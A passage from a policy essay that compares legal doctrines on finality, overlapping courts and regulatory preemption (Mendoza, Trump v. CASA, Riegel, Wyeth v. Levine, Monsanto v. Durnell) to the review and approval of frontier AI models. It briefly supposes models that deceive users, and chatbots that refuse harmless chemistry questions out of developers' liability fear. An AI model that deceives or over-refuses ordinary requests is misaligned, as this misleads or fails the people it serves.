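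**Whether the other side had a fair hearing.** The Tennessee employee had five months and his choice of witnesses. The university group had no hearing and probably did not know the review was taking place. It could not have asked for its prompt to be tested, because it had not yet discovered the prompt.

A regulator's finding about a model can go out of date. Courts face this problem less often because most judgments concern something that has already happened, such as a collision, and the facts of a past event don't change. Claim preclusion generally leaves people free to sue over a defendant's later conduct. By the same logic, an approval in March should have little bearing on an update in June.

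### When a court will reopen a judgment

Even between the original parties, finality has exceptions. Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets an American federal court relieve a party from a final judgment for any of these reasons:

- a mistake, surprise or excusable neglect;
- new evidence that the party could not have found in time with reasonable diligence;
- fraud, misrepresentation or misconduct by the other side;
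- a judgment that was void from the beginning;
- a judgment that the losing party has already satisfied, that rests on an earlier judgment since reversed, or that it would no longer be fair to keep applying;
- any other reason that justifies relief.

The party must ask within a reasonable time, and within a year if it relies on a mistake, new evidence or fraud.

Most of this would transfer well to approvals. An authority should be able to reopen an approval if the developer hid a bad test result, if somebody finds a working attack, or if the model has changed so much that the old finding no longer applies.

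The time limit would work badly for approvals of AI models. If someone discovers in the thirteenth month that a model can help make a nerve agent, that is as alarming as it would have been in the eleventh. The diligence requirement also makes more sense for the developer than for the authority. A developer that loses should not be able to come back with tests it could easily have run the first time. But if the NSA carelessly missed a fault, leaving the model on the market as a penalty would mostly harm the public.

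Only a party or its legal representative can use Rule 60(b). If an approval statute copied that restriction, the university group could only write to the authority, which would not have to respond. A better statute would let anyone submit new evidence and require the authority to answer within a fixed time, perhaps with a simple screening step so that frivolous submissions do not overwhelm it.

### What should bind the developer and the authority

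The comparison with courts best supports binding the developer. The developer chose to release the model, knew about the review, supplied most of the evidence and had a strong incentive to make its case. If the regulator refuses approval, the developer should not be able to keep resubmitting the same model with the same evidence until it finds a more lenient official. Where developers can choose among private verifiers, one verifier's refusal should bind the next unless the next explains what has changed or what the first got wrong.

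Finality should protect the developer in some ways too. An authority that approved a model after seeing all the relevant evidence should not fine the developer for releasing it, or withdraw the approval because a new administration dislikes the company. Withdrawal should require new evidence, a material change in the model, or a plain mistake in the first review. The US government's suspension of Fable 5 was based on the right kind of reason, whether or not the decision was correct. If an approval is withdrawn, the developer could also keep its protection for the months before the withdrawal, provided it had told the authority the truth. These rules would give the hospital group in the earlier example a fair amount of the certainty it wants without requiring anyone to stop testing.

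An outside group that formally joined the review would be in between. If it had access to the model, called experts and lost, it would have little reason to complain if the authority refused to hear the same objection again. It should still be free to publish the objection, since preclusion stops people from relitigating a question but not from saying that the court was wrong.

### Whether a public authority represents everyone

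A better argument than virtual representation for making an approval bind outsiders is that a public authority acts for the whole community and its officials answer to elected politicians. A law passed by Congress binds everyone, though nobody expects a personal hearing first. By the same reasoning, a university group would have no right to contest what its own government has decided on its behalf.

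Trammell points out that a precedent, an earlier ruling that later courts must follow, binds people who had no part in the first case, often on a question that preclusion would leave them free to litigate. If that is fair, he argues, a personal day in court cannot be as essential as the Supreme Court says. He would emphasize accurate results and people's ability to rely on them more, and would let courts bind more outsiders.

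He also thinks the present rule treats some defendants badly. If 99 people sue for a government document and lose, the hundredth can still win and share it with everybody, so the government has to win every case to keep the document secret. He describes the plaintiffs' position as "heads I win, tails I get a do-over". A developer could make the same complaint about facing a hundred regulators who can each block its model.

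The Supreme Court considered a version of this argument in *Taylor*. The FAA said that courts should be more willing to hold people bound by earlier rulings in cases about public rights, since the duty to release documents is owed to the public generally. The Court replied that a successful request gives the documents to the person who asked. It saw little sign of abusive repeat lawsuits and expected that precedent, along with people's reluctance to waste money, would prevent most of them. But it accepted that Congress may limit how many lawsuits people can bring to vindicate a public interest.

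Congress could therefore probably let only public officials ask a court to take an approved model off the market for endangering the public at large. A citizen with only a general worry about AI would personally lose little. But a customer whose business the model ruined has her own claim, which the official who approved the model never argued for her. The NSA's interests may not match hers either, since it was not looking for expensive mistakes.

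English law makes an exception to the *Hollington* rule for judgments that establish somebody's status or that concern a thing rather than a person, as *R v D.; R v J* confirms. After a divorce, for example, everybody has to treat the couple as divorced, including people who have never met them. An approval could similarly require everybody to accept that the developer may lawfully sell the model. But people who were not parties to the divorce do not generally have to accept the court's reasons for granting it, and an outside assessor could likewise accept that a model is lawfully on sale while denying that it is safe.

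The comparison with legislation has the same limit. Congress can set the level of risk the country will tolerate, and a researcher who would tolerate less has to accept that decision. But a statute cannot settle the factual question of whether a particular prompt produces instructions for growing a virus.

The argument from representation also applies only within a regulator's own country. British voters do not elect the president who appoints the NSA's director, so an approval made on behalf of Americans gives UK AISI no reason to treat the matter as decided for Britain.

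## Whether several courts should decide the same question

Rules on who must accept a judgment mostly protect people who have not yet had a hearing. American courts also sometimes let a question be argued again because several courts may answer it better than one. In *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on this reason when it let the federal government contest a point the government had already lost.

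Sergio Mendoza served as a doctor in the Philippine army during the Second World War. Congress had made it easier for foreigners who served with American forces to become citizens if they applied by the end of 1946. But for nine months in 1945 and 1946, no American official in the Philippines could naturalize them, because the Philippine government feared losing many of its people just as the country became independent. Mendoza applied in 1978 and argued that this gap had violated his constitutional rights. Other Filipino veterans had won with the same argument in 1975, and the American government had dropped its appeal after a new administration chose "a course of compassion and amnesty". The lower courts therefore refused to let the government dispute the point with Mendoza.

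The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Under *Parklane*, people who took no part in a company's first lawsuit can sometimes hold the company to a finding made against it. The Court would not extend this rule to the federal government, which was a party to more than a third of the cases filed in federal trial courts in 1982. If the government's first loss on a legal question bound it everywhere, no other court could consider the question, and the justices could not compare several appeals courts' answers before giving their own. The government would also have to appeal every loss, even one it was willing to accept. Mendoza therefore had to win the argument again, although fifty-three of the earlier veterans had been in his position and had already won it.

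The Court added that a new administration may properly disagree with the last one. For AI models, this applies to disagreements about policy but not about test results.

### What later courts can add

Lawyers call the process that *Mendoza* protects percolation. The United States has twelve regional courts of appeals, none of which has to follow another, so a legal question can get several answers before the Supreme Court takes it up. Coenen and Davis (2021), in *Percolation's Value*, describe five kinds of information that the justices might gain by waiting:

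- arguments and possible rules that the first court did not think of;
- a wider range of facts, so that the justices don't design a rule around one unusual case;
- evidence of how different rules work in practice;
- the public's reaction to them;
- a sign of how hard the question is, from whether the lower courts agree.

The law professors Coenen and Davis doubt that waiting for several courts to decide the same question is usually worthwhile, because the justices can get much of the information in other ways. Outsiders file briefs in about 98% of Supreme Court cases, roughly 800 briefs a year. Coenen and Davis accept that judges know some things that others don't, such as whether a procedural rule would work in a courtroom. But police officers and employers know more than judges do about how a rule would affect policing or hiring.

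Their objection is weaker for AI models because people can't write a useful brief about how an unreleased model behaves unless they have tested it, whereas anybody can read a statute and write to the Supreme Court about it. If an authority excludes outside testers, it can't make up the loss by inviting comments.

Federal agencies rely on percolation too. The law professors Estreicher and Revesz argued in 1990 that an agency may keep pressing for national adoption of its policy after an appeals court has rejected it, since no appeals court's ruling binds the whole country. Suppose two courts allow the Environmental Protection Agency to use private contractors as inspectors and a third forbids it. If the agency had to obey the third court everywhere, it would have to stop using contractors even where judges had approved them. The court least favorable to the agency would then set national policy,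 though it has no more authority than the others.

### Overlapping courts as a safeguard

Percolation assumes that a higher court will eventually choose an answer. Robert Cover, a Yale law professor, defended overlapping courts for reasons that don't depend on that assumption. His paper *The Uses of Jurisdictional Redundancy* (1981) considers how American state and federal courts can often hear the same kinds of dispute. According to Jay Tidmarsh's review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, Cover argued that competition between the two systems keeps either from stagnating through its judges' self-interest, ideological capture or resistance to new ideas.

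Cover's argument applies well to the worry that an AI authority might become too close to the companies it oversees, or might answer to politicians who want a particular result. A second body with different funders is useful even if its staff are no more skilled. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, an article on laws that both officials and private citizens can enforce, adds that the overlapping bodies should be diverse. Two offices that answer to the same White House would not meet this condition very well.

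The right amount of overlap depends on the dispute. In *Recovering the Social Value of Jurisdictional Redundancy*, Lahav recommends that judges consider, among other things, how deeply people disagree about the underlying question and how much harm inconsistent answers would do. By that test, loss of control is a strong candidate for several reviewers, because experts disagree about how to measure it. A second opinion on whether a developer filed its incident reports on time would be less useful.

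### Delay and unequal treatment

While courts disagree, people in the same position get different treatment depending on where they live. Companies don't know which rule to follow, and everyone pays for repeated lawsuits. Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote the *Mendoza* opinion, complained two years later that percolation makes sense for laboratory cultures but not for law. Coenen and Davis recount that he thought someone who lost years ago would take little comfort in learning that the Supreme Court had now adopted their argument.

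Justice Thurgood Marshall gave a grimmer example in 1983. Some of his colleagues agreed with him that a constitutional violation was probably occurring in death penalty cases, but they wanted more lower courts to consider the issue first. Marshall pointed out that the states would execute some of the prisoners in the meantime.

For AI models, the equivalent is leaving a dangerous model on sale while reviewers compare their findings. That is a reason to let an authority act on the first credible report of a grave danger, provided that it keeps examining the evidence afterwards. It doesn't justify banning further reviews, because then no later report could check the first.

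Coenen and Davis suggest an easier way to get some of the benefit. After taking a case, the Supreme Court could ask lower courts for their views on the question before deciding it. When the justices do decide to wait, Coenen and Davis would also like them to say what they hope to learn. An AI authority could borrow both ideas by giving several outside groups access during its own review and telling them which findings it is least sure of.

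### Courts that copy one another

Agreement among ten courts is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. *Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) presents a mathematical model of appeals courts in which each court has some private information about how the supreme court would interpret the law, and can also see what earlier appeals courts decided. Each court combines the two by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. As decisions accumulate, courts rely more on them and less on their own information, and they may end up following one another. The paper illustrates this with a law whose central provision the Supreme Court struck down after earlier rulings had upheld it.

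A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen to sensible judges. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely, and each court's own reading of the law has a 70% chance of being right. The first two courts read the law in the government's favor and rule that way. The third court reads it the other way, but with two readings against its own, the government's answer still looks more likely, so it rules for the government too. It would have done so whichever way it read the law, so its ruling adds no information. Every later court is in the same position, with only the first two rulings to learn from.

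The government has won all ten rulings, but those rulings rest on only two independent readings. Given that the two readings agreed, the chance that both were wrong is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. A lawyer who counted the rulings as ten independent readings would put the chance of error at about 1 in 5,000, which is far too low.

Real courts publish their reasons, which helps a later court notice when an earlier one only followed other courts. If the NSA clears a model with only the words "no objection," later reviewers have no reasons to examine. They may assume that the NSA had good ones, especially if they depend on the American government for access to the next model.

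This is a drawback of the middle position, and a reason for reviewers to say which findings they took from someone else. When the whole purpose of a review is to give a second opinion, reviewers should write down their own conclusions before they see anyone else's.

### Universal injunctions

A single trial judge can also settle a question for the whole country, at least temporarily, by issuing a universal injunction, which forbids the government to apply a policy to anyone. Federal courts issued about 127 of these injunctions between 1963 and 2023, and about 25 in the first 100 days of President Trump's second term.

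Three of those orders led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). Trump had told officials to stop recognizing children born in the United States as citizens if the mother was in the country unlawfully or temporarily and the father was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Three trial courts thought the policy was probably unlawful and blocked it everywhere, including for families who had not sued.

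The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that federal courts probably lack the power to block a policy for people who haven't sued. It didn't decide whether the policy in that case was lawful. A court may still give complete relief to the people who sued, even if others happen to benefit. The opinion gives the example of a woman who sues a neighbor for playing loud music at night. An order to turn the music down helps the whole street, but only she can enforce it.

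The government had complained that opponents seeking a universal injunction could sue in many courts and needed to win in only one, while the government had to win in all of them. Justice Sotomayor, who dissented, acknowledged the concern. The majority mentioned the government's argument but based its decision on history. English courts had offered no such remedy when Congress created the federal courts in 1789.

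The best argument for universal injunctions was about speed and equal treatment. Without one, two babies born on the same ward on the same day could have different legal status because only one mother had joined a lawsuit. Many of the people affected could not get to court quickly, and a plainly unlawful policy is no more acceptable when applied to someone without a lawyer.

Lower courts continued to allow nationwide relief after the decision. *Trump v CASA*, an online guide for lawyers, records three examples from the following four weeks. A judge in New Hampshire certified a nationwide class of people affected by the policy. Justice Alito had warned in a concurring opinion that careless use of class actions would let the universal injunction "return from the grave". An appeals court also upheld a universal injunction for a group of states, and a judge in Massachusetts kept another in place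 because people move across state lines.

A class action is less one-sided, though, because a final judgment binds every class member whichever side wins. If the government wins, it does not have to litigate against the same people again one at a time.

The Court also left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies must act, lets judges cancel an agency's decision for everyone. If Congress required AI models to be approved, one judge might still be able to cancel an approval nationwide.

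### When one verdict is enough

If any one reviewer can keep a model off every market, the most cautious reviewer sets the standard for everyone, and people who want to block the model need to persuade only that reviewer. *CASA* suggests limiting each refusal to the reviewer's own territory. A French refusal would keep a model out of France, but people in Canada could keep using it.

This should work reasonably well for a model that runs on the developer's computers, since the developer can turn away customers in a particular country. It won't work for a model whose weights anybody can download, because one government's permission to release it affects every other country. A developer would need only one permissive government, and countries that refused the model would have to live with its being available elsewhere.

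A developer in that position has the advantage that Trump's opponents had before *CASA*. In an article that Tidmarsh reviews on Jotwell, Helen Hershkoff and Luke Norris argue that American corporations have long used overlapping courts in this way, moving cases into federal court when that suits them and keeping consumers and employees in private arbitration when that suits them better. Tidmarsh had accepted Cover's case for redundancy on faith, and he concludes that the article weakens that case.

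The same could happen with private verifiers. Under a rule like Ohio's, a developer could hire three licensed firms, withhold two unfavorable reports, and show a court the third. Requiring developers to disclose every verifier they have hired and every report would remove much of this advantage, because the court could see that the favorable report was one of three.

Both problems come from letting a single verdict decide the outcome, so neither arises when reviewers can only publish their findings. Where a verdict must have legal force, a joint review could work like a class action. The developer would accept a refusal, and the participating governments would accept an approval, at least as a decision about whether the model may be sold. There is still a case for letting one reviewer stop a release everywhere for a few days if the harm could not be undone, because checking a report about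 a nerve agent is worth a short delay.

### Obeying a ruling without agreeing with it

American lawyers have long argued about whether other branches of government must accept the Supreme Court's reasoning or only its judgment in the particular case. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Court held that Scott remained a slave, that black Americans could not be citizens, and that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. Abraham Lincoln said he would not resist the judgment against Scott, but he refused to treat the reasoning as a rule that elected politicians had to follow. In 1862 he signed a law banning slavery in the territories.

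A century later, officials in Arkansas used a similar argument for a much worse cause. They said that *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, did not bind them because Arkansas had not been a party. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Supreme Court answered that its interpretation of the Constitution bound every state. Scholars still dispute how broadly that principle applies. But if officials could ignore each ruling until somebody sued them personally, constitutional rights would do little to protect people who can't afford a lawyer.

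The distinction is easier to accept for lower courts. The majority in *CASA* found it hard to imagine anyone denying that prosecutors in Maryland could still enforce a criminal statute after a judge in Alaska had found it unconstitutional. The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the administration would respect both the Court's judgments and its opinions, but did not make the same promise about trial courts.

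People can take Lincoln's approach to a decision about an AI model, obeying it while disputing it, without the danger that *Cooper* was meant to prevent. Nobody loses a right because a researcher disagrees with a test result. A state official who thinks the NSA missed something has to let an approved model go on sale if federal law says so, but she can publish her reasons for doubting the NSA's findings. If the NSA refuses approval, the developer has to keep the model off the market but should be free to publish its evidence and call the refusal a mistake. A customs officer or a procurement office can't use private doubts as an excuse for blocking a lawful product.

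### Questions of law and questions of fact

Percolation, the practice of letting several courts consider a question before a higher court settles it, concerns questions of law, while reviewers of AI models mostly deal with questions of fact. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that it is usually more important for a legal rule to be settled than for it to be settled correctly. For example, drivers can keep to the left or to the right as long as they all do the same. But settling on a wrong finding that a model can't help someone make a weapon has no such benefit, because the model can still help them make one.

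This makes a second look at a model more valuable than a second look at a statute. Disagreement also does less harm, because a company can read two contradictory test reports but can't obey two contradictory rules. Part of a model review does resemble law, however. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers need one answer within each country. Test methods fall in between. A common method makes results comparable, but while nobody knows which method is best, institutes can learn a lot by trying different ones.

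A critic could use the comparison with courts to argue against a second review. An appeals court considers legal questions afresh but usually accepts the trial court's findings about who did what. If judges think one hearing is enough for facts, perhaps one review is enough for a model.

But appeals courts defer to trial courts on facts largely because the trial judge heard the witnesses, and hearing them again years later would probably not make the findings more accurate. Testers can examine a model again, sometimes with better methods, if the developer has kept the old version and will let them use it.

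There is also no higher court to settle disagreements about AI models. In *Mendoza*, the Supreme Court accepted disagreement among lower courts partly because it could later resolve the conflict, whereas the British and American governments could disagree about a model indefinitely. They may not need a higher authority for a narrow factual question, because one institute can send the other its prompts and both can see what happens. Broader findings, such as whether a model would deceive its users in some unusual situation, are harder to settle this way.

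Timing is a greater difficulty. Nine years passed between the veterans' victory in 1975 and the decision in *Mendoza*. If reviewers examined an AI model one after another at that pace, its developer would replace it many times before they finished. The reviewers would have to work at the same time, which would also make it harder for them to copy one another.

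## How courts treat a regulator's approval of drugs and devices

Juries in product liability cases often examine products that a regulator had already judged safe enough to sell. Years later, after someone is hurt, jurors with no technical training hear experts from both sides and decide whether the design or the warning was defective. The customer in the opening example wants a court to do this for an AI model, and the developer wants the court to accept the authority's decision as final.

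American makers of drugs, medical devices and pesticides have made the developer's argument to the Supreme Court several times since 1996, with mixed results. They mostly relied on preemption, because the regulators are federal while negligence and product liability are mainly state law. Congress can expressly displace state law in a statute. Where it has not, a manufacturer must show a conflict, meaning that it could not obey both laws at once or that the state's law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve.

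### Twenty hours of review or 1,200

Congress brought medical devices under federal review in 1976, after injuries from products such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. The riskiest new devices need premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must find a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. But a manufacturer can skip premarket approval if its device is "substantially equivalent" to one that was already on sale in 1976. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 hours on a finding of equivalence. By 1990, about 80% of new devices in the riskiest class were reaching the market by the quicker route.

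Medtronic used it in 1982 for a pacemaker lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with one of these leads in 1987. It failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defective lead was the likely cause. When she sued for negligence in Florida, Medtronic pointed to a clause in the 1976 law that forbids states to impose safety requirements on a device "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

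The Court let her sue over the lead's design. A finding of equivalence shows only that a new device is no more dangerous than an older one, which may itself be dangerous. In its letter to Medtronic, the FDA had warned that the finding did not "in any way denote official FDA approval" and that suggesting otherwise would be unlawful. An AI developer that presented a clearance as proof of safety would be making the kind of claim the FDA had forbidden Medtronic to make.

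The Court also held that a state may allow lawsuits for damages when a company breaks a federal rule, because the state's duty then only repeats the federal one. Lawyers call these lawsuits parallel claims.

Twelve years later, the same company won under the same clause in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), because its device had gone through the longer review. The device, a balloon catheter, had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. His doctor had used it in a badly calcified artery, against the label's instructions, and inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the limit of eight. Riegel claimed that the design, label and manufacture were all defective.

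Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, said that premarket approval "is federal safety review", whereas a finding of equivalence is an exemption from it. After approval, the manufacturer has to make the device almost exactly as its application described. A jury that found the design unsafe would add a state requirement to the federal one, which the clause forbids. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that the ruling bars claims of strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in everything from design to marketing, where they go beyond the federal requirements. Patients can still sue under state rules that parallel those requirements.

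Scalia also argued that juries are badly placed to judge a device's design because they see the patient it injured and not the patients it helped. The FDA has to weigh both. It once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived, because a device with great risks can still be better than the alternatives. Regulators do have this advantage over juries, but Scalia overstated it, since a manufacturer can call doctors to testify about the people its device has saved.

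Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought it strange that Congress would respond to a series of injuries by taking away injured people's right to sue without creating any federal compensation for them. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who wrote in 1997 that approval and lawsuits were separate layers of protection and that even the most thorough review could miss a problem. *Bright Line Ruling in Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, a critical case note, adds that when the FDA approves a device by mistake, the patient now bears the loss.

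Few devices get this protection. In 2005 the FDA let 3,148 devices onto the market as equivalents and granted premarket approval to 32.

### Drugs and the warning that the regulator never refused

Congress wrote no such clause for drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Diana Levine, a professional musician who went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an antinausea drug, directly into her vein. Some of it reached an artery, where it causes gangrene, and doctors had to amputate her forearm. A slow drip would have removed almost all the risk. The label warned about arteries but not specifically about the danger of direct injection, and the jury awarded her $7.4 million.

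The FDA had approved the drug in 1955 and had dealt with the label several times since. In 1988 Wyeth submitted a revised warning about arteries that the FDA had suggested. The agency didn't respond for eight years and then told the company to keep the existing wording. The trial court found that the FDA had paid no more than passing attention to the dangers of direct injection, although there had been at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s.

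Wyeth argued that it could not have changed the label without permission. The U.S. Department of Justice supported the company, telling the Court that manufacturers could strengthen a warning on their own only for newly discovered risks. *Levine FDA Merits Amicus Brief* contended that approval should bar a lawsuit whenever the FDA had known about the relevant risk.

The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. FDA rules let a manufacturer add a stronger warning first and seek approval afterwards, and nothing showed that the FDA would have refused one here. The manufacturer, not the FDA, is responsible for its label at all times. In 2006, the FDA had declared that lawsuits like Levine's interfered with its work. The Court gave this statement little weight under *Skidmore*, because the agency had reversed its position without a good explanation and without inviting public comment.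 If the NSA announced that its clearances barred lawsuits, a court would probably be just as skeptical.

*Levine* left open what a manufacturer would have to prove to win. Patients later sued Merck because its osteoporosis drug Fosamax had carried no warning about an unusual kind of thigh fracture. Merck had proposed a warning about fractures, but the FDA rejected it, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019). In *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge, not a jury, decides whether the manufacturer has met its burden. According to SCOTUSblog, the manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve the change.

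An AI developer would rarely meet this test, because a regulator has little reason to forbid a safeguard. It might forbid a warning, though, for example by ordering a developer not to tell customers about a weakness that foreign hackers might exploit. If a customer then sued over the lack of warning, the developer would have a good argument, provided that the order had legal force and the developer had told the regulator everything it knew.

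### Roundup

In the most recent of these decisions, and the most favorable to manufacturers, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Monsanto, the maker of the weed killer Roundup. John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed a cancer of the blood. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as a probable carcinogen, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer and had approved the label without a warning. KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026) reports that Monsanto's lawyer told the justices not to let "a single Missouri jury second-guess that judgment".

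In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), decided on June 25, seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto. The pesticide law has a clause much like the one for devices, and Justice Kavanaugh's opinion treated *Riegel* as settling the matter. Monsanto had to use the label the EPA had approved, and a jury could not punish it for doing so. In an earlier pesticide case, *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court had allowed farmers to sue over a label that did not warn that the product would stunt their crops. Kavanaugh explained that the EPA had not reviewed whether that product worked, but had reviewed whether Roundup caused cancer. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS* (2026) describes the ruling as covering failure-to-warn claims "at least where EPA has affirmatively evaluated the risk".

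Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, relied on another part of the statute, which says that registering a pesticide is no defense to an offense under the act and is only "prima facie evidence" of compliance. Such evidence is sufficient unless someone rebuts it. On her reading, Congress had made registration a rebuttable presumption of compliance, but the majority had treated it as a defense. She pointed out that in 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that did not mention that the product could leak onto the user, and the next year it penalized Monsanto for selling the product with an inadequate label. Kavanaugh replied that the provision applies only when the EPA itself takes action against a manufacturer.

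He also thought it unfair to punish a company for using a label that the law required. This seems to be the majority's best point, but it depends on Monsanto having had no choice. Jackson found at least six occasions when the EPA had let companies add a cancer warning for particular states without prior approval. The majority also mentioned only in a citation that in 2022 an appeals court had set aside the EPA's latest decision on glyphosate.

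### What decided the cases

The wording of the statute mattered most in *Riegel* and *Levine*, which the Court decided about a year apart. Both cases concerned products that the FDA had approved after weighing their risks and benefits. Congress had written a preemption clause for devices but not for drugs, which is why Riegel lost and largely why Levine won. A thorough review is not enough to protect a manufacturer unless Congress has given it that effect.

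Where a statute has a preemption clause, the depth of the agency's review can decide whether the clause applies, as the two Medtronic cases show. The number of hours spent on a review is only a rough sign of its depth. The Court based its decisions on whether the agency had assessed the device's safety and then required the manufacturer to make the device as approved.

It also mattered whether the regulator had considered the specific risk that caused the injury. The EPA had studied the cancer risk for decades, while the FDA had barely considered the risk of injecting Phenergan directly. The exception is *Riegel*, where the Court did not ask which risks the FDA had considered, because the approval covered the whole device.

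Since *Albrecht*, full disclosure by the manufacturer has been an explicit condition for drugs. Disclosure plays a less direct role for pesticides. Kavanaugh pointed out that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm to the EPA or face penalties, and he gave this as one reason the public does not need lawsuits to keep labels up to date.

The manufacturer's freedom to make its product safer can also decide a case. Wyeth could be sued because it could have strengthened its warning on its own. Generic drug makers have to copy the brand-name label, and in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Court held that patients could not sue them over a missing warning. A patient's right to compensation can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name drug or the generic. The manufacturer's freedom to act seems to matter less where there is a preemption clause. Kavanaugh wrote that Durnell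 would have lost even if Monsanto could have added the warning on its own, because the EPA had not required it.

### Compliance as a defense

A manufacturer that loses on preemption can still tell the jury that it did what the regulator asked. State law determines how much this helps. The standard summary is section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 4, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce. Compliance is evidence that the product is not defective, but the jury may still find that it is. The judge in Levine's trial instructed the jury in roughly this way.

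As an exception, the institute's commentary allows a judge to treat compliance as conclusive if the standard is recent, addresses the very issue in the lawsuit, and was produced by a full, fair, thorough and expert process. These conditions resemble the factors in the preemption cases, but a judge can apply them without instruction from Congress.

Some lawyers and companies want a stronger defense, under which compliance would normally end the case. A regulator employs specialists and considers the whole population of users. Juries in different counties can reach opposite conclusions about the same label, and tens of thousands of people have sued over Roundup. Companies that fear juries may also overreact. Few people read a drug label with forty warnings, and a developer worried about lawsuits might make its chatbot refuse harmless questions about chemistry.

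The case against letting approval block lawsuits is that regulations are often minimum standards and can become outdated. The FDA first approved Phenergan 45 years before Levine's injury. Regulators also depend heavily on what manufacturers tell them, whereas an injured person's lawyer can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. In *Bates*, the Court described lawsuits as a possible "catalyst" that pushes manufacturers to look for injuries and update their labels. If a regulator makes a mistake, it doesn't compensate the victim.

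The institute's compromise seems about right for AI. It gives developers credit for passing a good review and gives regulators a reason to make their reviews good. California's new rule on audits is similar. Developers that want more certainty about how much credit they will get can ask for a more demanding review.

### Where a 30-day review of an AI model would fall

The American review of frontier models under the June 2026 executive order can be set beside the two routes for medical devices.

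| | Premarket approval | Finding of equivalence | Voluntary AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 1,200 hours of staff time | About 20 hours of staff time | Up to 30 days of access; staff time unknown |
| Question | Is the device safe and effective? | Is it equivalent to an older device? | How capable is the model at cyberattacks? |
| What the company supplies | Full reports of all known safety studies | Little information | Access to the model, if it chooses |
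| Later changes | Need permission if they affect safety | Device must remain equivalent | No permission needed |
| Legal basis | Statute with a preemption clause | The same statute, but the clause did not bar Lohr's design claim | Executive order without a preemption clause |

The length of the review is the developer's smallest problem. Seven people working full time for 30 calendar days would put in about 1,200 hours, as much as the FDA spent on a premarket approval. But FDA staff spent that time reviewing studies that the manufacturer had already completed, while the government's testers may have to run many of the experiments themselves.

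The bigger problem is that the AI review determines whether a model crosses the order's threshold of cyber capability, not whether it is safe. A model can cross the threshold and be safe, or stay below it and be dangerous in some other way. A finding of equivalence is at least based on a comparison of the new device's safety with that of an old one. The AI review therefore gives a court even less to rely on than the 20-hour device review that failed to protect Medtronic.

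It would not help a developer much in court to argue that the review is voluntary in name only and that no sensible company would launch without clearance. Monsanto won because the law required it to use a particular label. An informal clearance doesn't require a developer to release its model in any particular form, and the developer can still add a filter the next day, which puts it in Wyeth's position. The customer in the opening example could sue, and the clearance would be evidence at most.

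To bring the review closer to premarket approval, Congress would have to make it compulsory and have the regulator decide whether the model is acceptably safe for stated uses and against stated risks. Developers would have to hand over all their safety results, including the bad ones, and report serious incidents after release. The regulator would publish its reasons and could withdraw approval. Gottheimer's bill would do some of this, but a model that reached the market because the NSA missed its deadline would resemble the pre-1976 devices that stayed on sale without review.

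The restriction on changes is the hardest condition to copy. A catheter can stay the same for years, whereas developers alter their models constantly, often to make them safer. If a developer had to wait for permission before blocking a newly discovered way around its safeguards, the approval would make the public less safe. Congress could let developers add safeguards immediately and seek approval later, as the FDA does with drug warnings. A developer would then still be responsible for safeguards it failed to add, since a company free to change its product every week can't reasonably ask for the immunity of one that may not change its product at all.

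Congress would also have to say clearly whether it meant to stop lawsuits. After *Riegel* and *Durnell*, a clause that bars additional state "requirements" will usually bar jury verdicts too, unless another provision preserves them. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act uses similar language but exempts general laws that do not target AI developers. If a later draft dropped that exemption, injured people could lose their claims even if Congress never meant to make developers immune. If Congress wants immunity, it could create a fund to compensate people injured by an approved model, as it did for childhood vaccines in 1986.

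Even then, outsiders could keep testing. *Durnell* stops a state from requiring a different label, but Missouri may still ban the sale of Roundup. Anyone can petition the EPA with new evidence and ask a court to review a refusal. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) can keep calling glyphosate a probable carcinogen, and the EPA reopened the question in 2015 after IARC first did so.

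## Whether several reviews catch more errors than one

The Supreme Court's decisions on drugs, devices and pesticides depended mostly on what Congress had written, so they do not show whether a second review of a product catches much that the first missed. Simple arithmetic gives a rough answer for AI models, though the error rates used here are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

### Two reviewers who must both agree

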